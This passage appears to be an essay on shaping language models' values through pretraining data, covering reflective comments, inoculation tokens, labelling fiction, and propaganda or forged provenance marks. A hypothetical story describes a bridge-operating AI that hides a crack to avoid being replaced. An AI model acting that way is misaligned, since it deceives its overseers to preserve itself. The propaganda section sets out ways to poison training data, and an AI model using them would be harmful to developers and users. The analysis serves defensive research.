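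Reweighting (repeating some documents or sampling them more often) has less direct evidence. Tice and colleagues wrote new documents instead of repeating existing ones, so their results don't show whether a developer could get the same effect by finding the web's best articles about AI and training on each ten times.

Dataset builders may help most by keeping record fields such as source, date and genre, because a developer can't tag a story by these if the dataset holds only the text. The genre could come from the page's markup, checked by a classifier, and would take little space to store.

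### A model developer

A developer can decide when in training the model gets each document, what to place beside it, and how post-training builds on it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used all three. They inserted short comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents, covering harmful and harmless text equally by token count. Each comment was a first-person reflection on the preceding text in light of a constitution, written as the future assistant might write it. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training mix.

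The team tested three-billion-parameter models, trained on 500 billion tokens, on moral dilemmas that the comments had never targeted. The model with comments throughout pretraining picked the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than a standard model. A model that got the comments only at the end showed no such improvement, although it resisted harmful requests at least as well. Filtering out the harmful documents didn't change which values the model ranked highest.

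Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last 1% of training, which gave a score of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. The two teams used different documents and tests, so a developer can't yet assume that either schedule is better for values in general.

Minder and colleagues' gains on the dilemmas also depended on post-training with answers in the same reflective style. The advantage disappeared when post-training used the datasets' original answers. This is another reason publishers have little control, since a later stage they can't see may determine whether a lesson from pretraining affects the assistant.

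A developer can also tag text as good or bad, as Korbak and colleagues and Maini and colleagues did. Those tags describe what a text contains, and whether tagging its source or genre would change a model's values is a separate question.

### Marking a story as a warning

Suppose the Courier publishes a short story in which an AI operates Eastgate bridge. The AI finds a crack and hides it, because the council would replace the AI along with the bridge. The council praises its reliability until the bridge fails. The editor wants models to learn that this is what an AI should not do, and there are three ways to mark the story:

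```
JSON-LD          "genre": "cautionary fiction"
sentence         This story is a warning about AI that hides its mistakes.
developer's tag  [cautionary fiction]
```

An extractor will almost certainly remove the JSON-LD label when it processes the page. The label could help only if a dataset builder stored it and a developer turned it into a tag.

The sentence will probably reach the model, but a bare label seems to have little effect. Slocum and colleagues found that labeling plausible claims as false did little to keep a model from believing them, though they didn't test its conduct. When Minder and colleagues wrote their comments in the third person, as in an editor's note, the model followed the constitution barely better than one trained without comments.

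Stories seem to affect a model's behaviour even when the model can tell they are fiction. In *Story Imprinting*, every training example began with a user asking for a story, and the characters' habits still appeared in ordinary conversations. Anthropic's stories were also clearly fictional, and they improved Claude's conduct. Neither team compared labelled stories with unlabelled ones, so a label might still reduce the effect.

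The editor would do better to put the reasons into the plot. An engineer could find the AI's records and explain what its reasoning got wrong, or the AI on the next bridge, knowing that the council might replace it, could report a crack and explain its decision to do so. The story would then resemble the documents that worked for Tice and colleagues. It would still describe the deception, so a model could learn to recognise deception. One story would still be far too little text to have a measurable effect.

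A developer's tag could cover thousands of such stories from many publishers. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that labels value-relevant documents by source or as fiction during pretraining and then tests the model's behavior after post-training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it used a mark for a situation instead of a genre.

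O'Brien and colleagues invented a token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. The documents show AIs behaving badly in a "quarantine" mode, which the token names, and a commentary explains that they behave well everywhere else. After ordinary chat training, the team finetuned the model on harmful advice with the token in its instructions, then tested it without the token.

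| Model and test prompt | Harmful advice | Other misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No documents about the token | 49% | 41% |
| With the documents | 21% | 17% |
| With the documents, prompt says "quarantine mode" in ordinary words | 51% | 37% |

The mark worked, but ordinary words with a similar meaning brought most of the bad behaviour back. The method also didn't work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model, and increasing the documents sixfold from 300 million tokens made the results worse. The inoculation prompts that Tan and colleagues tested need no special documents. They did better than the mark against harmful advice and about equally well against other misbehaviour.

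The model's behavior before the finetuning on harmful advice is more encouraging for the Courier's editor. It almost never misbehaved, even when the prompt mentioned quarantine mode. Training on hundreds of millions of tokens about badly behaved AI, with a mark and an explanation attached, had done no visible harm by itself. But the team didn't train a model on the same documents without the mark, so the reason may be the explanation or the chat training rather than the mark.

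The choice of label also matters. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that Claude took the blackmail test for the start of a story, labeling a story only as "fiction" could be risky. The model would learn to associate deception with fiction, and it might treat an unusual real situation as fiction. A tag meaning "warning", backed by documents that explain the term, would be safer. Writing the reasons into the story is the best option the Courier controls, but the developer's tag is the only one of the three marks that could work at scale.

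### Propaganda and forged marks

A propagandist can do everything a well-meaning publisher can. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that someone could add documents about badly behaved AI to training data to make models worse, but point out that the effect was modest and easier methods exist. They also note that people with bad values can use any technique for shaping a model's values.

Propaganda in training data can shift a model's preferences without stating them. In another *Story Imprinting* experiment, characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they liked or disliked the work. The team removed any story whose narration stated the preference. The finetuned model then chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 66% of the time if the characters seemed to like spreadsheets, and 16% of the time if they seemed to dislike them. A filter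 that looks for stated opinions would miss stories like these.

Status cues can also help. The researchers wrote stories in which people argued about whether to prioritize future generations or people alive today, and gave the speakers sweatshirts and mugs from different universities. When the speakers from elite universities argued for future generations, the model took that side in 54.8% of its free-form answers, compared with 27.5% when the universities were assigned at random. Slocum and colleagues found no such effect from famous institutions when all the documents agreed, so status cues may matter more when documents disagree.

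In these finetuning experiments, a few thousand stories made up the whole dataset. A propagandist on the open web faces the same problem of volume as the Courier, but language models make it cheaper to produce text in volume. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million documents for their research, and a government could afford to do the same. Deduplication would remove exact copies, but not documents that a language model has written separately.

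A quality mark that developers trusted would make the propagandist's job easier. Suppose developers began giving extra weight to pages with this line:

```
<meta name="quality" content="fact-checked">
```

Anyone can paste a provenance mark into a page, so the worst sites would have the most reason to use it. If the mark also reached the training text as a tag, Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results suggest that a model would learn even false pages' claims more readily if the tag was right about 95% of the time, but not if it was right only half the time.

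Say that 10,000 honest pages carry the mark and 99% of them are accurate. If a forger adds 500 false pages, the mark is still right 94% of the time, and the false pages would probably benefit from its good record. If forgers add 10,000, it is right less than half the time, and it no longer helps anyone, including the honest publishers. A small, careful forgery is therefore more dangerous than a flood. (This is an extrapolation from experiments with artificial data, and nobody seems to have tested forged provenance marks in a web corpus.)

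One option is for developers to assign the tags themselves. A crawler records the address it fetched a page from, and nothing written on the page can change that record. A developer could tag each page with its domain, ignore any claims on the page about its quality, and use a special token that web text can't produce. The same precaution protects tags in prompts.

That would stop the forged meta tag, but a propagandist can still buy a newspaper's lapsed domain or register one that looks like the Courier's. Spam sites that MixtureVitae's developers had to screen out did this. Comments under a Courier article also carry the Courier's address, although the paper didn't write them. A developer could instead have a classifier score the text, but then a propagandist can write text that scores well.

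Signatures would help prevent impersonation. If the Courier signed its articles, a lookalike site couldn't produce a valid signature in the paper's name. But a propagandist can also sign their work under their own name.

A source's record of accuracy is harder to fake than a label. A developer could check a sample of each site's past claims against later evidence, base the tag on the result, and repeat the check in case the site changes hands. This takes work, and it would favour large sites with long records over a small paper like the Courier. It also works only for claims that someone can check, so it would not reveal that a site's stories always give the sympathetic character the same politics.
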